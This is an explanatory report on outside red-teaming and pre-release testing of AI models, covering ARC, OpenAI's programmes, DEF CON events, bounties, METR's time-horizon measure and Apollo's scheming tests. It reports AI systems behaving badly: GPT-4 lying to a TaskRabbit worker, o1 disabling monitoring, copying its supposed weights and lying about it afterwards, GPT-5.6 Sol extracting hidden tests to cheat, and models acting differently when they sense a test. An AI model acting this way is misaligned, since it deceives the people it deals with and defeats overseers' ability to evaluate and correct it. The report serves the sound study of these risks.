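The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, had a narrower task than the other testers. OpenAI gave it several early versions of GPT-4 to assess whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. A program that could do both might be hard to shut down, because someone would have to find every copy. *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), from the ARC team that later became METR, is dated three days after GPT-4's release and covers this work and ARC's evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude.

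A language model only produces text, so ARC had to give GPT-4 a way to act. It ran the model in a simple loop. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning and then a command, and a program executed the command and returned the result to the model. GPT-4 could also delegate parts of a job to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this system, starting on a rented server with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up more copies and make itself harder to stop.

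ARC broke the problem into smaller tasks. The ones listed in the system card are:

- sending a phishing message to a particular person
- installing an open-source language model on a new server
- making sensible high-level plans, including spotting the main weaknesses in its own situation
- hiding its traces on the server it was using
- hiring people through services such as TaskRabbit, where workers take on small jobs

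GPT-4 was ineffective at the overall goal, and OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet capable of it.

#### The CAPTCHA episode

One exchange from the test became much better known than the result. GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

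The episode shows that GPT-4 could tell a lie that fit the situation and that a person believed. The reasoning it wrote beforehand makes an innocent mistake unlikely. This was useful to know in early 2023, when it was less obvious that a language model would deceive someone to complete a task.

This example is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 could manipulate people on its own initiative. ARC had set hiring human workers as one of the tasks, so the model did not come up with the idea unprompted. ARC also had no good tool for letting the model use web pages, so a researcher carried out its browsing commands by hand. This is a single example, with no figure for how often the model lied or how often a lie worked, and the same model failed at the larger task.

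The blog essay *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* argues that most people know the TaskRabbit exchange only from sensational accounts of a lying AI, and that very few have read ARC's own six-page record of it. It also accuses ARC of publishing a web page with a pop-up note that contradicts the main text.

Other critics at the time had nearly the opposite worry, that trying to make a model escape was reckless because it might succeed. They also saw little sign of a security mindset in ARC's description of the work. ARC did have people monitoring the model, which was probably adequate for one that struggled with the basic steps but would be poor protection against one that could complete the whole task.

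#### What ARC could not test

ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, so it could not test how well the model would do after further training on this kind of task. It also had no access to the final version, which OpenAI said had a longer context length (it could take in more text at once) and was better at solving some problems. Both improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions.

OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model. But it published that statement with the release, so GPT-4 was already available to the public. The early versions had done badly enough in ARC's tests that it was reasonable to expect the final one to fail too, but this was an extrapolation that no outside tester had confirmed.

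### Pay, confidentiality and the decision to release

The Financial Times interviewed some of the GPT-4 testers in April 2023. They had each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most had earned about $100 an hour. If those hours were typical of all 50 or so experts, the six months of testing amounted to between 500 and 2,000 hours of work, at most about a year's work for one full-time employee.

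Nathan Labenz, a software entrepreneur and one of the 41 named testers, worked on GPT-4 much more intensively, for about two months. In an account published in November 2023, he said the group was too small and that many of its members had little skill at prompting and got little guidance from OpenAI. He also said that he took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, and that the company then dropped him from the programme. He was more positive about how OpenAI eventually handled the launch. This is only one person's account, but it illustrates that an expert who thought the testing was inadequate had no independent body to tell.

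Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in 2024, accepted several of these criticisms in general terms. They said external red-teaming takes a lot of time and money, and recommended fair pay, informed consent and mental health support for people who spend their days thinking like attackers. They defended tight control of information, arguing that a newly discovered jailbreak could help criminals. They also pointed out that testers with their own research or business interests get a head start on everyone else, a problem critics had mostly overlooked.

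The experts had no vote on whether or when to release GPT-4. OpenAI's acknowledgements state that taking part did not mean endorsing the company's deployment plans, which protected the testers' reputations. Ahmad and colleagues note that red-teamers and developers may disagree about what counts as safe, in which case OpenAI compares the findings with its own policies and decides whether to change the policy or the model. Ahmad and colleagues concluded that red-teaming needs accountability for the risks it uncovers and "externally specified thresholds". No one outside OpenAI had set such limits for GPT-4.

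OpenAI did ask outsiders about the timing of the release, because it worried that launching GPT-4 would push competitors to move faster and lower their safety standards. It recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how various choices would affect this pressure. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* includes the forecast but does not explain why OpenAI decided against the delay.

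### How this compares with the seven requests

By March 2023 OpenAI could reasonably claim to have met the first request, for extensive red-teaming. It had brought in dozens of specialists for several rounds of tests, though no rule required it to. It partly met the second request, to fix what red-teamers find, because it changed the model in response to their findings but released it with known jailbreaks.

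OpenAI began to meet the third request, which was to share methods and tools. The system card describes the testing in enough detail for another company to learn from, and OpenAI also released Evals, its software for running automated tests on models. The fifth request concerned the range of experts, who came from many professions but a narrow range of places and backgrounds.

The GPT-4 programme did little to meet the fourth and sixth requests. The experts worked for one company on one model, so they were not a professional community spanning several developers, although ARC's work on both GPT-4 and Claude was a small step towards one. Because OpenAI chose the participants, the programme was also not open to outsiders who had found a flaw.

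OpenAI wrote in the same report that it was "committed to independent auditing of our technologies", the subject of the seventh request. ARC's test came closest to such an audit, because an outside organisation examined a specific danger with access that the public did not have, but ARC could not examine the model that OpenAI sold. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, training data and computing power from the public, citing competition and safety, and said only that it planned to show further technical details to additional third parties.

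## The OpenAI Red Teaming Network and the sharing of methods (2023–2025)

OpenAI had recruited its GPT-4 red-teamers for that model's launch only. On 19 September 2023, it began recruiting for a standing pool, the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, with applications open until 1 December. Two months earlier, OpenAI and other companies had promised the White House that they would invest in red-teaming. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023) covered the network's launch.

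OpenAI listed 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, cybersecurity, anthropology and child safety. Applicants didn't need experience with AI. The company wanted people from many parts of the world, preferably with more than one language and no conflicts of interest. It would pay members for their time on projects, which could be as little as five to ten hours a year.

OpenAI chose the projects and contacted the members it thought suitable for each one, so belonging to the Network did not entitle anyone to test a particular model. Members worked under a non-disclosure agreement. They could still publish their own research, but OpenAI warned that red-teaming work might stay confidential indefinitely. It noted that it had published many earlier findings in system cards, so the public would usually learn what the testers had found from OpenAI.

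The fourth of the seven requests was for a community of red-teamers from different companies. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues had imagined that its members would advise outside organisations and campaign for policies that made red-teaming work better. The Network was a little like such a community, because OpenAI promised that members could discuss general practices and findings with each other between projects. But it was mainly a pool of contractors for OpenAI, which selected the members, set their tasks and controlled what they could reveal. A member who found an attack that also worked on a competitor's model would have needed OpenAI's permission to warn the competitor, at least if the attack came from confidential work.

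### GPT-4o

The best-documented campaign of this period tested GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. Their fields of expertise are the same 26 listed on the Network's application page, so OpenAI probably found many of them through the Network.

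They worked from early March to late June 2024, in four phases:

| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | What they could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, still in development | Single exchanges in speech and text |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Images as well, and some longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and release candidates with better safeguards | Longer conversations with speech, images and text |
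| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Live conversation with speech and video in the iPhone app |

This was a clear improvement on the testing of GPT-4, when outside experts had seen only early, unfinished versions, because testers in the last phase used something very close to the product. But the campaign didn't cover everything before release. OpenAI had started selling the text version in May, and external testing of the interface for developers was still going on when the system card came out in August.

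GPT-4o's testers were also a more varied group than GPT-4's, and between them they could speak to the model in 45 languages. Majumdar and colleagues report that most red-teaming is still limited to English, so this was real progress on the fifth request, for a wider range of experts. The totals don't show how many people tested each language, or whether one person covered several.

The testers' languages helped them notice that GPT-4o sometimes spoke a foreign language with a non-native accent. They also got it to repeat false information and make up conspiracy theories aloud, and worried that listeners would find such claims more persuasive in an emotional voice.

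One discovery was that GPT-4o would occasionally answer in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices and built a classifier, a separate program that monitors the output and cuts it off if the voice changes. In OpenAI's test on a set of recordings, some of which contained the wrong voice, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its alarms were correct 96% of the time in English and 95% in other languages, though OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier might be ending too many non-English conversations.

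This turned a chance observation into a repeatable test, since OpenAI can run the recordings again whenever it changes the model, without hiring anyone. But OpenAI chose the recordings and scored the results itself, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's own report of a perfect detection rate, even though outsiders had helped find the problem.

OpenAI also used the red-teamers' data to build other tests. One set covered questions about a speaker's personal traits. GPT-4o was supposed to refuse to guess someone's intelligence from their voice, for example, but was allowed to give a hedged answer about their accent. The share of correct responses rose from 60% for an early version to 84% for the released one.

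For many of the automated tests, OpenAI converted old written questions into synthetic speech. It noted that these tests could miss the effects of background noise and people talking over each other. Human testers had found anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the safeguards, so the automated tests were least reliable in the conditions where there were already signs of trouble.

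### How OpenAI runs a campaign

Ahmad and colleagues described OpenAI's general method in November 2024. Staff first decide which risks to examine by asking what might go wrong, who would be harmed and who would cause the harm. They choose first because they have seen early test results and know where the new model is likely to be stronger. Outside experts can then add to the list or make it more specific. The choice of risks affects whom OpenAI recruits. The company gave priority to science, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, and to misleading images and bias for the image generator DALL·E 3.

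The next decision is which version of the model to test. Engineers may have to prepare a version without safeguards especially for testing. A version with some safeguards lets testers attack the model's refusals while there is still time to improve them. A nearly finished system also has filters, but it may lack the monitoring used to ban abusive users. Testers can be sure of finding that monitoring only in the released product.

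Ahmad and colleagues consider these kinds of access effective for assessing the risks of a release. They accept that deeper access might help with interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, or with finding the full extent of a model's abilities. Casper and colleagues had argued earlier that year that testers need more access. The two views differ partly because OpenAI was describing how to find problems, which requires less access than showing that there are none.

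Testers then need an interface and instructions. With API access, they can write programs to automate attacks. The ordinary app shows them what customers will see. OpenAI also has a tool that displays several answers side by side, with set questions for testers to answer about them. This produces consistent data, but testers filling in a form are less likely to explore and find something unexpected. The instructions can be open-ended or can specify the risks to investigate. They also describe the model and its known limits, which might have helped the GPT-4 testers who reportedly got little guidance.

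Red-teamers record the prompt, the answer, the type of problem, how serious they think it is, and often why. OpenAI's staff then compare the examples with company policy.

Finally, OpenAI turns some of the examples into automated tests. Red-teamers had found prompts that made DALL·E 3 produce images that were sexually explicit, showed self-harm or could spread misinformation. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like these. DALL·E 3 receives its requests through a language model, which can refuse a user's request or rewrite it. A classifier based on GPT-4 checked whether the language model had refused each bad request or rewritten it to be acceptable.

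OpenAI acknowledged that automated red-teaming tends either to repeat familiar strategies or to produce original ones that don't work. It proposed having a language model generate harmful goals and training a second model to achieve them, rewarding the second model both for succeeding and for differing from its past attempts. This can produce more varied attacks, but people still have to decide what counts as success.

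Ahmad and colleagues expected that as models improved, fewer people would know enough to judge whether an expert-level answer was dangerous. They also warned that a campaign's findings go out of date because companies often change models after release, and that smaller organisations may not be able to afford this kind of testing. The 2020 authors had hoped that pooling red-teamers would solve the cost problem.

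### What the companies shared

The paper by Ahmad and colleagues is good evidence that OpenAI met the third request, for sharing methods. Another developer could run a similar campaign by following it. OpenAI had also shared some tools in Evals, its public collection of tests. One of these tests measures how well a model can compress a message and then recover it, much like the tests that followed the Base64 discovery in GPT-4.

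Other developers described their methods through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) contains case studies from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind had used one language model to generate around 500,000 opening questions for another, called Gopher, to find ones that drew offensive replies. A third model scored the replies because there were too many for people to read.

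Anthropic's work was slower and needed more expertise. Over six months in 2023, the company spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts. They identified the obstacles that prevent people from carrying out a biological attack and tested whether the model could help someone overcome them. Anthropic taught the experts to jailbreak its models and gave them a secure interface without the usual monitoring. They found that the models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed information at an expert's level, though in most areas they studied this was infrequent. Anthropic concluded that future models without safeguards could speed up the misuse of biology, perhaps within two or three years. It described red-teaming as "presently more art than science".

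The Frontier Model Forum went on to publish guidance on related subjects, including *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* in July 2024, which draws on interviews and workshops with safety experts from member companies. All this helped spread knowledge between competitors, which the 2020 report had predicted would be difficult. But the 2023 case studies contain no prompts or test data, so a reader could imitate the procedures but not check the results. In a brief on information sharing, the Forum describes a developer's disclosures to government as voluntary and dependent on what both sides agree is useful. Because the people exchanging methods mostly worked for the companies, the Forum was closer than the Network to a community that spans developers, but further from one that includes outsiders.

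### Testing the model or the whole system

Majumdar and colleagues' complaint that red-teaming stops at the model also applies to these methods. Software that uses a model may pass it corrupted data. Users may rely on the model too much, and agents that are harmless individually may cause harm when they interact. Some effects, such as changes in people's habits or jobs, appear only after long use. Prompting a model for a few hours would miss most of these problems.

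Microsoft's case study offers a partial answer. In late 2022, more than 20 Microsoft specialists tested GPT-4 without the company's safeguards. When engineers later used the model to build Bing Chat, a search assistant, more than 50 specialists attacked the product in weekly rounds and passed their findings to the people who measured and fixed problems. The second group had the first group's list of risks but still found new ones. Microsoft concluded that developers must test both the model and the applications built on it.

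Majumdar and colleagues are right that testing the model alone is insufficient, but some companies had already recognised this. Testing the model first is still worthwhile because the same weakness may affect every product that uses the model. But Microsoft's testers were mostly its own employees, so the last phase of GPT-4o's testing is better evidence that a company can let outsiders attack a nearly finished product.

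Neither example deals with the slower effects. Majumdar and colleagues recommend monitoring systems for changes in behaviour after release, and sharing information between those who test the model and those who study how people use it. They acknowledge that this would be difficult to coordinate and that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI. Red-teamers are also probably not the right people to study changes in employment. A company could accept most of this objection and conclude that it needs other kinds of research alongside red-teaming.

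### The public gets a turn

In August 2023, a month before OpenAI announced the Network, thousands of people attacked chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence organised the event with White House support, and Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied models. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part, which works out at about 74 messages each. Mislove (2023), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called it the first public event of its kind.

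Participants chose challenges from a Jeopardy-style board. These included getting the models to produce political misinformation, show bias, reveal private information or claim to be sentient. CyberScoop described the results as exposing wide gaps in the models' safety systems. But the results could not show how often ordinary users would encounter such failures, because the participants were all trying to cause them. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* noted that the organisers did not claim in their report to settle how common the problem was.

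The event came closer than the Network to the community the 2020 report proposed, because people from many backgrounds tested several developers' models on a shared platform. It was also much more open, but as a one-off contest it gave participants little opportunity to develop expertise together or follow up on their findings.

The 2024 event was smaller and more methodical. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes a shift from looking for prompts that would trick several models to practising how to report flaws in one. Participants used Inspect, a free testing framework built by the UK's AI Safety Institute, to test OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 hackers looked for behaviour that the model's documentation did not describe properly. A panel from OLMo's safety programme decided whether each submission justified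 a change to the documentation and paid for those that did.

This matched Brundage and colleagues' suggestion that companies pay for reports even when no fix is ready. It also required participants to show that a published statement was wrong or incomplete, which is more useful for checking a developer's claims than a collection of embarrassing answers.

### Bounties

OpenAI opened a bounty programme for security flaws in April 2023 and had paid rewards for 409 of them by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These were conventional vulnerabilities, such as ways to get into someone else's account. The 2020 report had recommended that developers pilot bounties for bias and safety problems, which often don't involve a security breach.

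In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a public safety bounty. It covers cases where an outsider hijacks a user's AI agent by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads, perhaps to steal the user's data. The attack has to work at least half the time. This rule makes reports easier to check, but it excludes attacks that work only 5% of the time, which could still do a lot of damage if the same text were sent to thousands of people.

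The public programme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI handles the more serious ones through private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of the company's biological safety questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI doubled the reward and made the programme permanent in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement.

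It makes sense to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, at least until the company has fixed it. But outsiders then can't tell how many people have succeeded or how long the repairs took, a weakness of private submissions that Brundage and colleagues had foreseen. OpenAI has gone beyond the pilots proposed in the sixth request, but it learns much more about its models from the bounties than outsiders do.

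### Protection for testers without an invitation

Many researchers test AI products without joining a programme. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that the companies' terms of service discouraged this work. The terms banned jailbreaking and deliberately producing harmful content, and it is hard to test a safeguard without attempting one or the other. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied other people's work.

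Longpre and colleagues also described less visible effects. Some researchers chose milder attacks to avoid trouble, or shared results only with close contacts. Others thought that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances of getting into its access programmes. They based these observations on informal discussions and acknowledged that their sample left out people who had been too worried to do the research. The observations can't show how widespread the problem was, though studies that never happened would be hard for anyone to count.

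Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. One was a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. In the United States, a company might otherwise sue under laws against hacking or bypassing copyright protection. The worry was plausible, since OpenAI had argued in its dispute with the New York Times that the newspaper's investigation of its model amounted to hacking.

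The other was a technical safe harbour to stop companies from closing researchers' accounts, because a legal promise is of little use to researchers who can no longer log in.

Longpre and colleagues answered the objection that criminals would call themselves researchers by arguing that protection should depend on what a person had done, judged afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. This works well for lawsuits but is less convincing for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to block suspicious activity while it is happening. For accounts, Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or giving suspended users a proper appeal. Vouching would reduce the companies' control over who can test their models, but it might not help an artist with no institution behind them.

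More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour from security research to "model vulnerability research" and academic work on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. At that time, Anthropic and Meta promised protection only for security research and reserved the right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith.

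Researchers also need somewhere to send their findings, particularly when the same attack works on models from several companies. Majumdar and colleagues supported a proposal for coordination centres that would accept reports in a standard format and forward them to everyone affected. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports about its Llama models, and a government agency might subscribe to reports about cybersecurity. This would provide some of the benefits the 2020 report sought from a community of red-teamers without requiring the companies to share staff.

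In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bounty programmes for others, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that developers can adopt. The company already had a version for conventional security research. CyberScoop reports that the US Justice Department decided in 2022 to stop bringing hacking charges against good-faith security researchers. That policy applies only to criminal prosecution, so a researcher who tests a model without permission still relies on the developer not to sue them or close their account.

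## METR and Apollo Research as testers before release (2023–2026)

The team that had tested GPT-4 for the Alignment Research Center became a separate nonprofit, METR, in December 2023. Apollo Research began publishing results on new models in August 2024, starting with GPT-4o.

METR mainly measures what a model can accomplish on its own over a long task, while Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its developers or users did not intend. A model might be able to sabotage a company's research but have no tendency to do so, or have the tendency but lack the skill to do it undetected. A reassuring result from one group therefore doesn't make the other's work unnecessary.

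METR lists 15 evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. It did 12 in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic and three, on Chinese models, without the developers' involvement. The list in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* has 16 entries up to July 2026, with 12 on OpenAI's models, three on Anthropic's and one on Meta's. Google's models appear on neither list.

### Measuring ability in human time

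METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Readers often mistake it for how long the model itself can keep working.

To calculate the horizon, METR needs tasks and an estimate of how long each one takes a person. In its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used 170 tasks. They ranged from very short software jobs to machine-learning research problems that require experiments, and most of the time estimates came from contractors who had done the tasks themselves. The model then attempted every task, and METR fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

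$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ is the slope, which controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses a logarithm, going from one hour to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from four to eight. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

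Suppose a model has a time horizon of 2 hours, meaning that it completes half of the tasks that take a person that long. Suppose also that its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. An 8-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the chance of success is $1/(1 + e^{1.2})$, or about 23%. A 30-minute task is two doublings below it, and the chance rises to about 77%. The model reaches 80% only on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes or less.

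The tasks are also tidier than most real work. METR noted that agents able to solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. It therefore treats the horizon as a rough upper bound on what a model can do in messier settings.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. At 80% reliability, the horizon was about 30 minutes. GPT-5 had scored 2 hours 17 minutes three months earlier.

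The interval is wide mostly because the scores depend on which tasks were chosen, and a different selection would tend to move every model's score in the same direction. A comparison between two models is therefore more reliable than either score alone.

METR also examined how much the horizon estimate depended on its own decisions. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible cheating, and staff who read them agreed in 14 cases. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the horizon to nearly 4 hours, dropping seven faulty tasks would have raised it to about 3 hours 30 minutes, and doing both would have raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes. These changes did not alter METR's conclusion, because that conclusion concerned much longer horizons.

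METR was trying to rule out two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and a model that could acquire computers and money, keep them, and avoid being shut down. Because companies use new models internally before selling them, METR projected OpenAI's progress six months ahead, using a pessimistic reading of the trend. The projection gave a time horizon of about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR adopted 20 hours as a safer upper limit. It judged that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would be too unreliable to pose either danger.

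The weakest step in METR's argument is probably the inference from a model's time horizon to the danger it poses. METR has extensive data on which software tasks models complete, but its view that a 20-hour horizon is too short for a tenfold acceleration rests on judgement and experience with earlier agents. METR acknowledged that an algorithmic breakthrough could also break the trend.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of the measure

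By mid-2026, METR could no longer get a usable figure for one of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others it inserted code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to score it.

METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

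An attempt in which the model cheats can reasonably be scored as either a failure or a success. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work, so counting the attempt as a success seems wrong. But scoring it as a failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly and only cheated because that was quicker, and it isn't possible to tell from the attempt alone whether it could have.

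METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR had intended its own measurement to be the main evidence and had to rely partly on OpenAI's instead.

*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* gives a METR estimate for that model with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. As models improve, they complete nearly all of the shorter tasks, so the estimate depends increasingly on a few long ones, which are expensive to write and to have people attempt.

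METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, on five difficult tasks. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety policy.

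Two months later Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and found none of them useful. Tasks like this are harder to cheat on because there is no hidden answer to find, but people have to mark them, which is slow and subjective.

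### Apollo's tests for scheming

Apollo's best-known results concern o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, released in December 2024. Apollo placed the model in simulated workplaces where it could read files and run commands, with instructions to pursue a goal. While working, the model came across information that put the goal in conflict with what its developers wanted, such as a memo about replacing it. The scenario also offered a way to act on this information, for example by disabling a monitoring system or copying a file labelled as the model's own weights.

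Apollo calls this "in-context" scheming because the model gets both the goal and the knowledge of the conflict from the material it is given. The test doesn't require the model to have a hidden goal from training.

OpenAI's system card for o1 reported that the model tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of runs in which it believed it would be shut down for pursuing its goal, and tried to copy its supposed weights in 2% of runs in which it found memos about its replacement. In another scenario, where o1's goal differed from the user's and Apollo had not told it to pursue its own goal strongly, it manipulated data to advance that goal in 19% of runs.

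Apollo then questioned the model about what it had done. Apollo reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, published the same month, that o1 kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions. Apollo tested six models for the paper, and five of them, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, schemed in at least one scenario.

The low rates are evidence of ability, since a model that lies convincingly in 2% of runs evidently can do it. But they are a poor guide to how often o1 would scheme in ordinary use, because Apollo deliberately built situations where scheming helped the model reach its goal, and in many of them told it to achieve that goal above all else. The tests also didn't establish that o1 could have escaped from OpenAI's servers, since the "weights" were only a stand-in file.

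Apollo later compared runs with and without such a strong instruction. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that stronger models schemed more often and more carefully, but that rates varied widely between tasks. A single average can therefore hide a task on which the model nearly always schemes. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* argues that nobody should report such a rate on its own, because some errors show up only when a person reads the transcripts.

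Apollo also tests how good a model would be at sabotage if it tried. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored nearly perfectly on some of these tasks and did better than the human comparison group. By then Apollo could not easily argue that models were too weak to do damage by scheming, as it had about GPT-4o and several later models. It had to rely more on evidence that models would choose not to, and that evidence was getting worse.

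### Models that recognise the test

In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tested whether o3, a successor to o1, behaved better when it thought it was being tested. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought and let it continue from the edited version. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

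This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because models may recognise the most artificial scenarios most easily and may also behave well in them for other reasons. The researchers mostly avoided this problem by changing the reasoning and leaving the scenario alone.

The same project trained models to reason about rules against deception before acting. Covert actions fell from around 13% to 0.4%, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. But the models often noticed they were being tested, so part of the improvement may have been limited to tests.

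In February 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, preliminary tests had found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model's output so often mentioned being in a test that Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Declining was more honest than publishing a low rate of misbehaviour and letting it reassure readers, but it left the public without Apollo's assessment of one of the year's most capable models. In May Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had seen.

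OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later example, where Apollo gave the model a simulated research job on the welfare of AI models in which it could falsify data labels. GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo then told Astra how inaccurate data would harm welfare, the model produced no false labels in 20,000 runs.

The difference between the two models is far too large to be chance. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 50.6% of samples at its highest effort setting and 41.1% at the second-highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the second-highest setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because it showed so much awareness of being evaluated and testing lasted only a few days.

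Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of the runs it does. If it recognises half the tests, Apollo would measure a rate of 2%. If it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate would fall to 0.2%, although the model's conduct with real users hasn't changed. Excluding the runs in which the model mentions a test would correct the figure only if it mentioned every test it recognised.

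There is evidence that a model's test awareness doesn't always show in its output. When Anthropic examined the internal state of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model's output stated the suspicion in 0.8%. Anthropic could make this comparison because its researchers can examine the model's internal state, which outside testers generally can't.

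### What access the testers had

The terms of METR's and Apollo Research's work have varied by developer, model and tester, and they cover more than testing the model. In March 2026, for example, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would carry out sabotage, and Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy along with other material (METR, 2026).

The table sets out selected evaluations, and a dash means that the terms are unclear, not that the company refused.

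| Model and date | Tester | Version without safeguards | Chain of thought | Internal information | Company review of the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1, December 2024 | Apollo | — | Unclear; OpenAI hid it from users | — | — |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | — | Yes | OpenAI's answers to questions | OpenAI had to approve it |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | None listed | Yes, for a sample of runs | Answers to a checklist and some confidential details | OpenAI had to approve it |
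| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | METR (review of a risk report) | — | — | Unredacted risk report and other material | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Yes, a "railfree" version | Yes | Updated answers and reports of incidents | OpenAI had to approve it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Apollo | — | No | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | — | Yes, for two of three days | — | Appeared in OpenAI's system card |
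| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | — | — | — | Anthropic could review and edit it |

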